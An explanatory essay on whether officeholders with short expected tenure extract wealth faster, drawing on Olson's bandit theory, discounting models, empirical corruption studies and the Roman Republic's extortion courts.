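# Short Tenure as an Incentive for Officeholders to Extract Quickly

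## How long an official expects to stay, and what counts as extraction

The short-tenure claim is that a governor who expects to leave his province next summer will extract wealth from it faster than one who expects to govern it for twenty years. The American economist Mancur Olson gave the claim its best-known form in the early 1990s by comparing bandits who roam with bandits who settle.

An older tradition holds nearly the reverse. Ancient Greeks and Romans rotated their most important offices to keep anyone from becoming entrenched, and Andrew Jackson, US president from 1829 to 1837, defended rotation as a cure for the corruption of long-serving officials. *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) recounts that history before testing Jackson's view on Italian mayors. Olson and Jackson can both be right, because Olson was talking about the time an official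 has left and Jackson about the time already served. The word "tenure" covers both, which causes a good deal of confusion.

### What counts as extraction

Extraction is what an officeholder takes for private benefit through embezzlement, bribes, confiscation or excess taxation. A tax collector extracts if he demands a tenth more than the legal rate and keeps the extra, but not if he collects the legal rate and hands all of it to the treasury, however much taxpayers resent him. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) draws a similar line, counting bribes and the theft of government resources but not shirking, in which an employee steals time from the government rather than money.

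The law is a workable test of extraction for a mayor or a customs officer, but it works badly for a king, who can legalise whatever he wants to take. CORE Econ's *Modelling a self-interested political elite*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, offers a test that does not depend on the law. It defines political rent as the yearly revenue that rulers keep for themselves after subtracting the cost of public services, which includes the wages they would have earned as civilians. If services cost $5 million and revenue is $105 million, the rent is $100 million a year, whether the money came from an income tax, bribes or mining concessions. Tanzania's agricultural marketing boards, the textbook's example of a hidden tax, bought cash crops from farmers at low prices and sold them abroad at much higher ones. Under this test, whether such a margin counts as extraction depends on who kept it.

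### Time horizon and discount factor

A person's time horizon is how far ahead he still cares about the consequences of an act. Economists usually express it through a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a gain one period from now relative to the same gain today. In the standard formula, which *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces to a 1937 article by Paul Samuelson, a gain *k* years away is multiplied by (1/(1+ρ))^*k*, where ρ is the yearly discount rate. At a rate of about 11 per cent, the factor is 0.9, so 100 coins are worth 90 now if they arrive next year and 81 if they arrive the year after.

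Frederick and his co-authors distinguish time preference from time discounting, which the formula treats as one. Time preference is impatience. Time discounting covers any reason for caring less about the future, including doubt that a later gain will arrive. An officeholder always has some doubt of this kind, because he may be removed from office. In *Instability and the Incentives for Corruption*, Campante, Chor and Do (2008) therefore use the chance of surviving in office from one period to the next as the discount factor.

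Suppose an official can take 100 coins from the treasury now, or leave them to grow into 120 and take those next year. His own discount factor is 0.9. If he is sure of his post, he compares 100 with the first product below; if he has an even chance of dismissal, he compares it with the second:

0.9 × 120 = 108, and 0.5 × 0.9 × 120 = 54.

So an insecure official steals today while a secure one waits, even if both are equally greedy and patient. In 1834, the Scottish economist John Rae made a similar observation about private spending. He wrote that sailors and soldiers were prodigals, and that people who lived extravagantly in deadly climates became thrifty once they moved somewhere healthy.

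The formula is convenient, but Frederick and his co-authors report that researchers have found virtually every assumption behind it false in at least some situations. The short-tenure argument assumes only that people put less weight on a gain they may not be around to collect.

An official's time horizon can also extend beyond his time in office. *Property rights in dictatorships*, which compares rule by kings, generals and parties, finds that monarchies protect property relatively well. It attributes this to dynastic succession, because the prospect of an heir, with a familiar elite around him, leads everyone at court to plan further ahead. An official who fears prosecution after he steps down also has a reason to care about what happens once he leaves.

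### Four meanings of tenure

*Time already served* is the easiest to count. A mayor who won office six years ago has served six years.

*Expected time left*, or expected tenure, is how much longer the official thinks he will stay in office. Nobody can observe it directly. If the risk of removal is the same every year, expected time left is 1 divided by the yearly probability of removal (CORE Econ). A 10 per cent risk means ten more years on average, and a 5 per cent risk means twenty.

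An official on a *fixed term* knows when the appointment ends, but not whether renewal, promotion or neither will follow.

A *final term* is one after which the law bars an official from serving again. During it, he no longer has an incentive to behave well for the sake of future terms. Economists call this the last-period problem.

Years served and expected years left can move in opposite directions. A governor in the eighth year of an eight-year limit has served a long time but has at most a year left, while an autocrat in his eighth year can probably expect more remaining years than he could in his first. Clague, Keefer, Olson and colleagues (1996) checked this for autocrats in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, using coups between 1948 and 1982. They put the chance of a coup attempt at 32 per cent in an autocrat's first year, 20 per cent in his second, and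 below 10 per cent in most years beyond the sixth. Their explanation is that army officers obey when each expects the others to obey, and that this expectation grows stronger with time. They therefore used years served as a stand-in for expected years left. They were not very concerned about old age, since even an 80-year-old American man could expect to live more than five further years. The stand-in is reasonable for autocrats, although the figures include failed attempts and so overstate the yearly risk of losing power. It is wrong for anyone under a term limit, who has less time left with each year served. *Corruption and politicians' horizon*, a comparison of 137 countries between 2000 and 2015, avoids this problem by entering term limits, term length and turnover as separate variables.

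How long an official lasts depends partly on how much he takes. In CORE Econ's worked example, a dictator faces a 10 per cent yearly risk of removal for reasons unrelated to taxes, so he could expect ten years in power if he took no rent. He maximises his rent by raising $57.5 million a year against costs of $5 million, which cuts his expected stay to five years. In CORE Econ's *Scope for political rent-seeking under different political systems*, the same $25 million tax rise shortens the rulers' expected stay by 3.57 years in the less democratic regime and by 6.25 years in the more democratic one. So if a historian finds that short-lived rulers stole, the theft may have shortened their rule.

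### Why short tenure might bring more theft, or less

An official with little time left has less reason to preserve what he could take later, which is the incentive Olson had in mind. Campante and his co-authors formalize it in a model that becomes very simple if one leaves out bribes and any spending on staying in power. Each year the ruler takes an amount *E* from a stock *K*, and what he leaves becomes next year's stock, *A*(*K* − *E*)^γ, where γ is a number below 1, so each extra coin left behind yields less than the one before. The ruler keeps leaving coins until the last one's yield next year, multiplied by his chance α of still being in office, equals one coin today. Once the stock settles, he takes the share 1 − αγ of it every year.

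With γ at one half, a ruler with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year takes 55 per cent of the stock, and a ruler with a 50 per cent chance takes 75 per cent. If *A* is 20, the secure ruler keeps a stock of 180 coins and takes 99 a year, while the insecure one keeps a stock of 100 and takes 75. If the insecure ruler inherits the secure ruler's 180, he takes 155 in his first year and leaves 25. The secure ruler still steals more over the long run, so "faster" has to mean taking a larger share of what is there. Campante and colleagues define corruption this way, as illicit income divided by the resources available at the start of the period.

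Selection changes who holds the post without changing anyone's behaviour. A short or precarious office may attract people who mean to profit quickly, and voters or kings may keep some sorts of official and drop others. The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Coviello and Gagliarducci point out that mayors who favour local contractors may last longer if the proceeds help them win elections, or leave sooner if voters punish them. Smart and Sturm (2013) argue that a term limit makes office less valuable, so politicians pretend less and follow their own preferences, which lets voters see sooner whom to remove. If so, expecting a shorter time in office weakens discipline but can still leave better people in charge.

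Selection also makes simple comparisons unreliable. *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior*, a study of US state legislatures, points out that people who win enough elections to reach their term limit may differ from people who do not, in ways that affect their conduct whatever the incentives. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, partly addressed this problem by studying US governors, whose term limits vary between states and over time. They isolated the incentive by comparing governors who had served equally long but differed in whether they could run again. They isolated the effect of having survived an election and gained experience by comparing governors with the same term-limit status in different terms. They measured taxes, spending and borrowing costs, so the study covers performance in general and theft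 only indirectly.

The learning channel comes from Jackson. Officials need time to build corrupt ties and skills. In *Political tenure, term limits and corruption*, Tsur models opportunistic incumbents as getting better with experience at embezzling as well as at running public services.

Coviello and Gagliarducci have the most direct evidence that longer tenure can worsen procurement. They studied public-works auctions held by Italian towns between 2000 and 2005, comparing towns where the sitting mayor narrowly won another term with towns where he narrowly lost to a newcomer. One additional term for the same mayor meant about 11 per cent fewer bidders per auction and a winning discount 5.7 per cent smaller. It also made it 25.6 per cent more likely that a single firm won repeatedly. The extra cost was about 3,400 euros on an average job of 540,000 euros, or well under 1 per cent. The way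 Italy introduced term limits helped them rule out the last-period problem. Parliament set a two-term limit in March 1993 but did not count terms that had begun earlier, so some mayors reached their final term in their second and others in their third or later.

If officials learn how to steal on the job, short tenure should reduce extraction, whereas the incentive argument predicts that it increases extraction. An official who is new to his post and has only a year to serve has a strong incentive to steal but few of the contacts he needs to do it. The two predictions for four kinds of official are as follows.

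| Official | If he steals because little time is left | If he steals because he has built ties |
|---|---|---|
| New, one-year posting | More | Less |
| New, expects decades | Less | Less |
| Long-serving, expects to stay | Less | More |
| Long-serving, final term | More | More |

The last row shows why final-term studies need care. A second-term mayor who cannot run again has more experience and is less accountable to voters than a first-term mayor, so either difference could explain extra theft in his second term. The test in the first row avoids this problem, as does comparing officials who have served equally long.

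Bribery also depends on how long the firm paying the bribe expects the official to stay. A firm that wants a concession lasting several years will pay more to a minister it expects to be there to honour the deal. Campante and his co-authors call this the demand effect, and contrast it with the horizon effect, in which insecure officials embezzle more. In their model, a firm pays nothing to an official who is certain to be gone next period. Short expected tenure should therefore increase direct theft and reduce this kind of bribery, so whether it appears to raise or lower corruption can depend on which of the two a researcher measures.

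### Theft committed and theft detected

Officials who steal try to hide it, so court archives record only the thefts that somebody noticed, reported and chose to prosecute. If two groups of a hundred officials each contain forty thieves, and investigators catch half the thieves in one group and a quarter in the other, the archive will list twenty thieves from the first group and ten from the second. A reader relying on the archive would wrongly conclude that the first group was twice as corrupt.

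Length of tenure may well affect an official's odds of getting caught, and the effect could go either way. An official who leaves after a year may be gone before anyone checks his accounts, but he may also lose the power that kept his accusers quiet. A long-serving official has had time to learn what inspectors look for, and sometimes to choose the inspectors himself.

Researchers have several ways to measure corruption without archival records, which Olken and Pande review. The easiest is to ask people how corrupt they think their officials are, and most cross-country indices rely on this. But perceptions are a poor guide to actual corruption. In Indonesian villages that were building roads, a 10 per cent rise in the money that went missing raised the probability that a villager reported any corruption by only 0.8 per cent. Villagers were far better at spotting inflated prices than missing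 gravel, and most of the theft was through missing gravel. Perceptions also change with press freedom. After President Suharto fell in 1998, Indonesia's score on Transparency International's index, where 10 is clean, dropped from 2.0 to 1.7 in a year. Insecure new officials may have stolen more than Suharto's officials did, or newspapers may have become free to report the theft. This ambiguity is a problem for the short-tenure claim because the fall of a long-lived regime is a natural place to test it.

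Bribe-payers will often answer questions about what they paid, because paying carries little stigma, but they may exaggerate. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, researchers rode with truck drivers on more than 300 trips and saw over 6,000 illegal payments. When asked, drivers on comparable trips reported about double what the observers had seen.

Researchers usually measure embezzlement by subtraction, comparing a sum before officials handle it with the sum afterwards. For the Indonesian roads, engineers dug out core samples, worked out what each road should have cost and compared that with the village accounts. About 24 per cent of the spending was missing. They also built small test roads to learn how much material is lost without any theft. Without such a check, researchers could mistake bad bookkeeping for theft.

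Market prices are a more indirect measure of extraction. When Suharto fell ill, shares in the firms closest to him dropped. By one estimate based on those movements, the connection accounted for about 23 per cent of the best-connected firms' value. This measures what investors thought access was worth, not any actual payment. Prices have an advantage for historians, though, because where governments sold offices, the accounts still show what buyers paid.

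Audits provide the evidence closest to what a court would want. Olken and Pande warn that audit findings reflect both how much an official stole and how badly he hid it, so a clean report on an experienced mayor could mean that he is honest or that he has learned to hide theft. Auditors also have to distinguish theft from incompetence. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, uses the phrase "passive waste" for money that officials lose without pocketing it, and gives procurement in Italy as one example. The more expensive contracts under long-serving Italian mayors would fit a mayor who had grown lazy about as well as one who took kickbacks. Coviello and Gagliarducci lean towards collusion because the same firms kept winning and the works were delivered later, but they did not observe any bribes.

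## Olson's argument about roving and stationary bandits

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) took his question from a monarchist in a poor southern Italian village, quoted in a 1958 book by Edward Banfield. The man thought monarchy was the best kind of government because a king owns his country and, like the owner of a house, "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". Olson was a convinced democrat, but he accepted that an owner has a reason to look after his property, and he asked how much of the villager's argument was right.

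### Why a thief would settle down

Olson first asked why large societies have governments at all, given how much everyone gains from peace. In a band of fifty or a hundred hunter-gatherers, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of order, so voluntary agreement can be enough to maintain it. In a population of a million, each person would bear the full burden of his own efforts to keep the peace but receive only about a millionth of the gain. Olson therefore expected that no large society had founded its government by agreement, and he knew of none that had.

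Olson found his alternative by chance, while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. A warlord would conquer a territory with an armed band, declare himself its lord, tax the inhabitants heavily and keep much of the proceeds. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and had defeated the fairly large force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits. Their preference seems strange because White Wolf's men took what they wanted and left, while Feng kept taxing people year after year.

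Olson argues that the two kinds of theft have different effects on how much people produce. Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain if its farmers expect to keep two thirds, and 10 sacks if they expect to lose everything. A raider who always takes everything gets 10 sacks a year. A settled thief who takes a third gets 33, and the farmers keep 67. The settled thief also gains by killing anyone else who tries to rob the farmers, since he cannot tax grain that another thief has taken. Olson calls him a stationary bandit. He thinks most governments began this way, with bandits who found that they could take more by ruling than by plundering and then gave themselves exalted titles.

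White Wolf and Feng differed in two ways, though. Feng expected to be there next year, and he was the only thief in his territory. Even a patient raider who spared half a village's grain would leave it for the next gang. Feng's popularity could therefore come from his monopoly as much as from his time horizon. A Roman governor or a mayor in his final term usually has a monopoly like Feng's and differs from him only in having little time left, so the contrast between White Wolf and Feng is weaker evidence about short tenure than it first appears.

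Subjects also may not gain much from a settled thief. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, models a population in which each person chooses farming or banditry, and farmers divide their time between working and guarding the crop. Without a ruler, half the people become bandits and everyone ends up with a quarter of what a full-time farmer could produce in safety. A single ruler who hires guards drives out the bandits and total output rises by 60 per cent, but he takes the entire increase, leaving each farmer with the same quarter. If he is also better than bandits at taking crops by force, farmers spend more time protecting themselves from him and end up with only 4/27, or about 15 per cent. So Feng's subjects may have had good reason to prefer him, but people under a ruler more effective at extraction might have been better off with the bandits.

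### How much he takes and what he pays for

Olson's stationary bandit acts out of self-interest, raising taxes until a further increase would discourage so much work that his receipts would fall. Olson thinks the village monarchist missed that the owner of a house can charge rent only on the house, while an autocrat can charge a monopoly price on everything in the country, including people's labour. He also rejects the phrase "predatory state", since such a ruler is more like a rancher who waters and guards his cattle than a wolf hunting elk.

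The ruler provides water and guards his subjects because he has an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in the society large enough that he loses noticeably when it grows poorer. If he collects one third of any extra income, he will spend 10 coins on a road that raises the country's income by 36, because he gets 12 back. He will not build the road if it would raise income by only 25, because he would get back about 8, even though his subjects would gain about 17. He keeps spending until the last coin raises national income by three coins, the reciprocal of his one-third share. Olson calls this the reciprocal rule, and it applies to a share of any size.

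Under the same rule, a ruling majority that receives four fifths of national income, counting both its earnings and what it transfers to itself, stops taking when the last dollar transferred costs the country $1.25. An American lobby whose members earn 1 per cent of the country's income has no reason to stop until each dollar it wins costs the country $100.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove formally what Olson had argued in words. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, restates their model. A country would produce income *Y*(*G*) if nobody paid tax, where *G* is what the ruler spends on public goods such as roads and law courts. A tax at rate *t* discourages work, so that only a fraction *r*(*t*) of that income appears. The autocrat chooses *t* and *G* to make his surplus as large as possible:

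*t* · *r*(*t*) · *Y*(*G*) − *G*.

The tax rate that maximizes revenue does not depend on *G*, so he can set it first. He then spends on public goods until the last coin spent brings in one coin of tax, which means *t* · *r* · *Y*′(*G*) = 1, where *Y*′ is the extra income from one more coin of *G*. Dividing by *t* gives *r* · *Y*′ = 1/*t*, which is the reciprocal rule.

McGuire and Olson extend this to groups by adding *F*, the fraction of the country's market income that the rulers earn for themselves. Their total share of income is then

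*S* = *F* + (1 − *F*)*t*.

An autocrat who earns nothing in the market has *F* = 0, so his share is just the tax rate. As *F* grows, the rulers suffer more of the damage that their own taxes cause, and they tax less. Suppose that a tax of 10 per cent destroys 10 per cent of potential income, a tax of 20 per cent destroys 20 per cent, and so on, and that potential income is 20 times the square root of *G*. The model then gives these results:

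| Rulers' share of market income | Tax rate | Spending on public goods | National income | Surplus the rulers take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (autocrat) | 50% | 6.3 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| One fifth | 37.5% | 9.8 | 39.1 | 4.9 |
| One third or more | 25% | 14.1 | 56.3 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that once the rulers earn a third of the market income, self-interest alone leads them to stop transferring anything to themselves and to govern exactly as the whole population would have chosen. McGuire and Olson call such a ruling group "super-encompassing". The one-third cut-off depends on the numbers assumed here.

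The tax rates in the table are hard to reconcile with modern budgets. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, Dourado compared 162 countries and found that the more democratic ones had larger public sectors. At average wealth, he estimated government spending of about 24.5 per cent of GDP for a fully autocratic country and 37.5 per cent for a fully democratic one. Some of this gap may arise because a dictator's bribes, confiscations and hidden taxes do not appear as public spending. Olson had also warned that democracies need not redistribute less than dictatorships, because lobbies and small parties have narrow interests. This caveat makes his theory compatible with Dourado's figures, but the theory then predicts little about taxes, since it allows democracies to tax either more or less than autocracies.

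The more serious gap for the short-tenure claim is that these equations do not include time. McGuire describes the autocrat as "enduring", with an infinitely long-lived dynasty. Skaperdas points out that the 1996 model is static, so it contains no formal argument that settled rulers behave better than temporary ones. He credits Herschel Grossman and Suk Jae Noh with a 1994 argument of this kind, in which a ruler who overtaxes and neglects public goods is more likely to face a successful revolt. The proof thus concerns the size of the ruler's stake, while the claim about how long he keeps it rests on the 1993 article's verbal reasoning.

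### The ruler with a year left

Much of the return on a mill or an orchard arrives years after somebody pays for it, so people build fewer mills and plant fewer orchards if they expect the ruler to seize them. In Olson's argument, an autocrat who plans to collect taxes for decades therefore wants his subjects to believe that their property is safe, courts will enforce long loans and the coinage will keep its value.

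Olson then supposes that the autocrat cares only about getting through the next year. He gains by seizing any convenient asset whose tax yield over that year is less than its total value. He also gains by defaulting on his debts, ignoring long-term contracts and printing money, which causes inflation only later. When the ruler has no reason to consider the country's future output, Olson says, he has become a roving bandit.

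A ruler who is secure in power can also have a short horizon over a particular province, because war, as Olson observes in a footnote, makes it uncertain which territory he will hold. Olson thinks this may help explain why the earliest states arose mainly on farmland surrounded by desert, mountains or sea, where borders were easier to defend.

### When seizure pays

The rule is easy to put into numbers. Take a mill worth 100 coins that earns 10 a year, and a ruler who taxes its earnings at one third, so that it brings him 3.33 a year. Leave discounting aside for now. If he can get 30 coins by seizing the mill and selling what he can, seizure equals nine years of tax:

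30 ÷ 3.33 = 9.

A ruler gains by seizing the mill only if he expects to stay less than nine years. If he could sell it for its full value of 100, the break-even point would be 30 years, and very few rulers can expect to stay that long.

How much he gets depends largely on how easily he can move the asset or sell it, as in these illustrations:

| What the ruler seizes, each worth 100 | What he can get for it | He gains if he expects to stay less than |
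|---|---|---|
| A canal, good only for scrap | 10 | 3 years |
| A mill, sold in a hurry | 30 | 9 years |
| Cattle, driven to market | 60 | 18 years |
| Gold coin | 100 | 30 years |

A ruler who expects to last five years would take the mill, the cattle and the gold but leave the canal. A shorter horizon should therefore change which assets officials take as well as how much they take, and owners of portable wealth are most at risk. Olson's wording, which refers to "convenient" assets and their "total value", corresponds to the bottom row. His rule overstates the incentive to seize anything a ruler cannot carry off or sell.

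A higher tax rate also makes seizure less tempting, because the ruler already collects more from the owner each year. A ruler who taxes the mill at one half collects 5 coins a year, which lowers the thresholds for the mill and the gold to 6 and 20 years.

The simple rule has a weakness in that it ignores discounting. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, 3.33 coins a year forever are worth only 33.3 coins today. The threshold for the mill rises from 9 years to about 24, and the gold is worth taking even if the ruler expects to reign forever.

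The effect on other owners must be what restrains him. Suppose the seizure frightens them out of investments that would have brought the ruler another 10 coins a year in taxes. Leaving the gold alone is then worth 13.33 coins a year, or 133 coins today if he reigns forever, and he holds back if he expects to stay more than about fourteen and a half years. This is Olson's argument, since he wrote that subjects who fear expropriation invest less and that the ruler's tax collections fall in the long run. Comparing one asset's tax yield with its value leaves out most of what the seizure costs him.

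A ruler's restraint also depends on what his subjects already believe. If they expect him to rob them, they will have stopped investing, so he loses little by doing it. An autocrat would like to promise that he will never confiscate, but he can overrule any judge who tries to hold him to it. Olson concluded that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible and that his own account of the settled ruler was somewhat too optimistic. Even under a king who intends to protect them, people may bury their silver in case he falls ill or somebody worse succeeds him.

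### Long live the king

Olson thought the most interesting evidence for this was how much people used to care how long their monarchs lived. A king who expects ten more years on the throne has less reason to rob his subjects than one who expects a single year, so it is in their interest to mean it when they shout "long live the king".

An heir gives a king reason to count revenue collected after his death. Suppose a king expects to live eight more years and can get 30 coins for the mill. With no heir, he seizes it. If he expects his daughter to rule for twenty years after him and values her revenue as much as his own, he counts 28 years of revenue and leaves the mill alone. If he values her revenue half as much, her twenty years count as ten and he still leaves the mill alone, though he is tempted to seize the gold in either case.

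Olson used this argument to explain why hereditary rule has been so common, even though a king's son is almost never the most talented candidate. An absolute ruler cannot allow any institution strong enough to choose the next ruler, because it would also be strong enough to remove the present one. Dictatorships are therefore prone to succession crises. A widely accepted heir makes a crisis less likely and gives the monarch a reason to plan ahead.

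Olson's historical evidence is thin. He says that confiscations, repudiated loans and debased coinages are almost beyond counting, but he does not show that rulers with little time left committed more of them. Subjects may also have prayed for the king's health because they feared a civil war over the succession, whatever they thought of his tax policy.

### Why property is safer under politicians who leave soon

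Olson thought property rights were secure for generations only in stable democracies, so expected tenure cannot be all that matters in his account. A president or prime minister often expects to leave within a few years, and Olson admitted that democratic leaders have perhaps even shorter tenures and time horizons than the typical autocrat. If tenure alone mattered, property should be least secure in democracies. Yet people in stable democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, and capital flees there from dictatorships even though returns are lower.

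Olson's explanation is that an independent court enforces property rights, and its judges stay in office when politicians leave. In the mill example, a prime minister with four years left would collect 13 coins in tax if she left the mill alone, and 30 if she could seize and sell it. But a court would return the mill to its owner, so she would gain nothing by seizing it, however soon she was leaving office. Courts therefore reduce the proceeds of seizure, which also depend on how portable the asset is.

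A short horizon gives an officeholder a motive to confiscate, but it leads to confiscation only when the officeholder also has the power to do so. This makes Olson's claim narrower than his bandit analogy implies, but I see no contradiction, because he was describing autocrats when he wrote about the ruler with one year left.

Comparing safe democracies with dangerous dictatorships reveals almost nothing about the effect of time horizons, because the two differ in their courts as well as in tenure, and tenure alone would predict the opposite pattern. A fair test has to compare officeholders who have the same powers but expect to stay for different lengths of time. Economists have since tried to do this using rulers' duration in power and armed groups in Congo.

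Olson's argument also suggests looking for short-horizon behaviour in a democracy among the decisions that courts don't usually block. Judges will stop a minister from taking a factory, but they rarely stop her from borrowing too much or neglecting repairs that will fall due after she leaves office. Olson accepted that democracies lose a good deal of efficiency because their leaders serve short terms.

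### Secure rulers who plundered anyway

The economist Tyler Cowen never found the argument fully convincing. In *Are stationary bandits better?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he objects that Olson treats the settled ruler as something like a profit-maximising firm, while Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power or something more idiosyncratic. He also argues that a ruler with a long future ahead of him has more to lose, and so may resist liberalisation more fiercely for fear that a richer and freer society will overthrow him.

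Olson has a good reply to the objection about Stalin's motives, because he never supposed that autocrats want money for its own sake. He thought their most expensive goals were military power, prestige and territory, and a dictator needs revenue for these as much as for palaces. Olson credited Stalin with a method of extraction that gave Soviet-type regimes a larger share of their countries' output than any other regimes had obtained. Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson is Now Online* explains that Stalin remained a stationary bandit while confiscating a huge amount of wealth because he nationalised land and nearly all capital.

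The mill example shows how confiscation can benefit even a ruler who expects to stay for a very long time. If he seizes the mill and keeps it running, he collects all 10 coins a year instead of 3.33. He gains however long he expects to rule, unless bad management destroys more than two thirds of the mill's earnings or the seizure frightens off other investment. Stalin had little private investment left to frighten off. Soviet farmers also owed fixed quotas to the state and kept the proceeds of small private plots, so they still had a reason to work an extra hour. A historian therefore cannot infer from mass confiscation that a ruler had a short horizon.

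The reply works less well for Mao. His Great Leap Forward, the industrialisation drive that began in 1958, ended in a famine that killed tens of millions of the people he was taxing. Calling the famine a revenue maximiser's mistake does not test the theory, since any disaster could be explained that way. The better defence is that Olson's claim is about how much the same ruler would take if he expected a shorter time in power. Cowen's point about motives does not show whether Mao, whatever he wanted, would have taken more if he had expected to rule for only one more year. Olson himself called pure self-interest a caricature that he had adopted for simplicity.

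Cowen's other objection does answer it, because it implies that a longer horizon can make a ruler worse. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, builds a model in which this happens. A group in power decides how much to spend on infrastructure. Roads raise output, but they also help opponents organise, so each extra road increases the chance that the group loses power. The group builds until

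its share of the extra output = 1 + β · *p*′ · (value of holding power − value of being out of power).

The 1 is the cost of the last coin spent, β is the group's discount factor, and *p*′ is how much that coin adds to the risk of losing power. In Robinson's basic version, a road lasts only one period, so a patient group benefits from it no more than an impatient one does. But the patient group cares more about losing power, so it builds fewer roads. If power is worth so little that the opposition would not bother to take it, the last term disappears and Olson's result holds again.

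Robinson's cases are rulers who had the long tenure and large stake in the economy that Olson thought a good ruler needed. Rafael Trujillo ran the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961 and came to control about 85 per cent of its economy. His fortune at his death was larger than a year's GDP, but the country had not developed rapidly. Three members of the Somoza family ruled Nicaragua from 1937 to 1979 and owned roughly a third of the economy, while income per head grew by 0.8 per cent a year, the slowest rate in Central or Latin America. In Zaire, President Mobutu thought good roads helped his opponents, and he let a network of 90,000 miles shrink to about 6,000. By contrast, Robinson found no sign that the leaders who oversaw rapid growth in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had comparable personal stakes or planned dynasties.

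These are striking examples, but Robinson chose them because they were notorious. Trujillo's stake is also awkward evidence, since he acquired it by expropriation and its size shows how much he had already taken. The stronger evidence is that he still did not make the country flourish once he owned most of it.

It is harder to establish whether these men expected to last. Robinson concedes that a dynasty may rule for decades while constantly fearing a coup, in which case its long reign was luck and its horizon was short. He therefore looks at how the rulers behaved and planned, and he reads the histories of the Somozas and of the Duvaliers in Haiti as showing that both families felt secure for many years. He says the Bourbon kings of France also felt secure when they tried to inflate away their debts.

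If infrastructure lasts into later periods in Robinson's model, a patient ruler gains more from building it but also has more to fear from it. Which effect is larger depends on the country, and Robinson treats it as an empirical question.

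## Roman governors and the extortion courts

A provincial governor under the Roman Republic had nearly autocratic power in his province, usually for a year. He commanded the troops, heard the important lawsuits and supervised the taxes, and no court in the province could overrule him. His position closely resembled that of the ruler Olson imagined with one year left. Historians know a good deal about the worst governors because Rome set up a court to try them and Cicero, Rome's most famous advocate, published his speeches.

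### A year in a province

By the first century BC, a politician elected consul or praetor, the two highest annual offices, normally served his year in Rome and then went abroad to govern a province. The Senate decided which provinces would go to former consuls and which to former praetors, and the men drew lots for them. The posting lasted a year, but the Senate could extend it, and often did during a war or when it had no successor to send.

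The Republic paid its governors no salary, because Romans regarded office as an honour for men of property. A governor received only an allowance for staff and supplies. Elections could cost a fortune. In *The Trial of Gaius Verres*, Cowles (1917) describes a professional briber who promised to keep one candidate out of a middling office for 500,000 sesterces. Many politicians borrowed to pay for their campaigns. In 61 BC Julius Caesar's creditors tried to stop him from leaving for his province in Spain, until Marcus Crassus, one of the richest men in Rome, guaranteed part of the debt.

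Debt can have an effect that looks much like that of a short horizon. Suppose a governor owes 5 million sesterces and takes only enough from his province to repay it. He must take all of it in one year if he serves one year, but only 1 million a year if he serves five. Over five years, a province with five such governors pays 25 million, while a province with one pays 5 million. Short terms can therefore be expensive for provincials even if no governor steals more because he is leaving soon.

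Roman law protected officials in office and men away on public business from prosecution, so a governor's subjects had to wait until he went home. They then had to send envoys to Rome, find somebody to speak for them and persuade a Roman jury. Short terms had one clear advantage that Olson's argument leaves out, since a governor could be tried after only a year in office.

### Who judged the governors

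The first restraints on governors were modest, such as a law of 198 BC that limited what they could demand from their provinces for expenses. In 150 BC Servius Sulpicius Galba, governor of part of Spain, offered the Lusitanians generous peace terms, then slaughtered or enslaved most of them after they surrendered. A tribune, an official who represented ordinary citizens, proposed a special court to try him. Galba wept before the assembly, brought out his children and begged for mercy, and the people voted the proposal down.

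In 149 BC the tribune Lucius Calpurnius Piso got the lex Calpurnia passed, which created Rome's first permanent criminal court. It tried cases of *repetundae*, meaning money to be claimed back, and a convicted governor only had to return what he had taken. The jurors were senators, like the governors. Betts and Marshall (2015), in *The Lex Calpurnia of 149 BC*, describe the historian Erich Gruen's explanation that the Senate saw tribunes stirring up popular anger against governors and feared losing control of foreign policy. A court of senators would have kept such cases in the Senate's hands.

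The court acquitted four of the first five governors who came before it. Politicians also used it against one another, so the record of Roman extortion trials is partly a record of feuds. In 138 BC four former consuls prosecuted their enemy Quintus Pompeius, and soon afterwards the general Scipio Aemilianus prosecuted Lucius Aurelius Cotta, who had not governed a province. The court acquitted both men.

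Gaius Gracchus tried to reform the extortion juries. A law of 123 or 122 BC, part of his programme though another tribune carried it, replaced senators on the juries with *equites*, the wealthy class just below the Senate. It also doubled the repayment and let provincials bring cases themselves. But the equites included the *publicani*, businessmen who bought contracts to collect taxes in the provinces. Cowles points out that a governor who wanted a friendly jury now had to let these men do as they liked. In 92 BC an equestrian jury convicted Publius Rutilius Rufus, who had helped to restrain the tax collectors in the province of Asia, now western Turkey. He then retired to Asia, the province he was accused of robbing.

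The dictator Sulla gave the juries back to the senators in 81 BC, and they changed again in 70 BC. The main laws were these:

| Law | Who judged | What a convicted governor faced |
|---|---|---|
| Lex Calpurnia, 149 BC | Senators | Repaying what he took |
| Lex Acilia (the Gracchan law), 123 or 122 BC | Equites | Repaying double |
| Lex Cornelia (Sulla's law), 81 BC | Senators | Repaying perhaps two and a half times as much, and banishment |
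| Lex Aurelia, 70 BC | One third senators, one third equites, one third a group called the *tribuni aerarii* | As before |
| Lex Julia, 59 BC | Mixed juries, as in 70 BC | Repayment and, on some accounts, exile |

Caesar carried the lex Julia as consul, and it remained the basis of Roman law on extortion for centuries. It covered a governor's staff as well as the governor, and it banned the supposedly voluntary gifts that governors used to demand. The governor also had to leave copies of his accounts in two cities of the province and deposit another in Rome, so a prosecutor could compare them. Equites who took bribes as jurors remained exempt from punishment.

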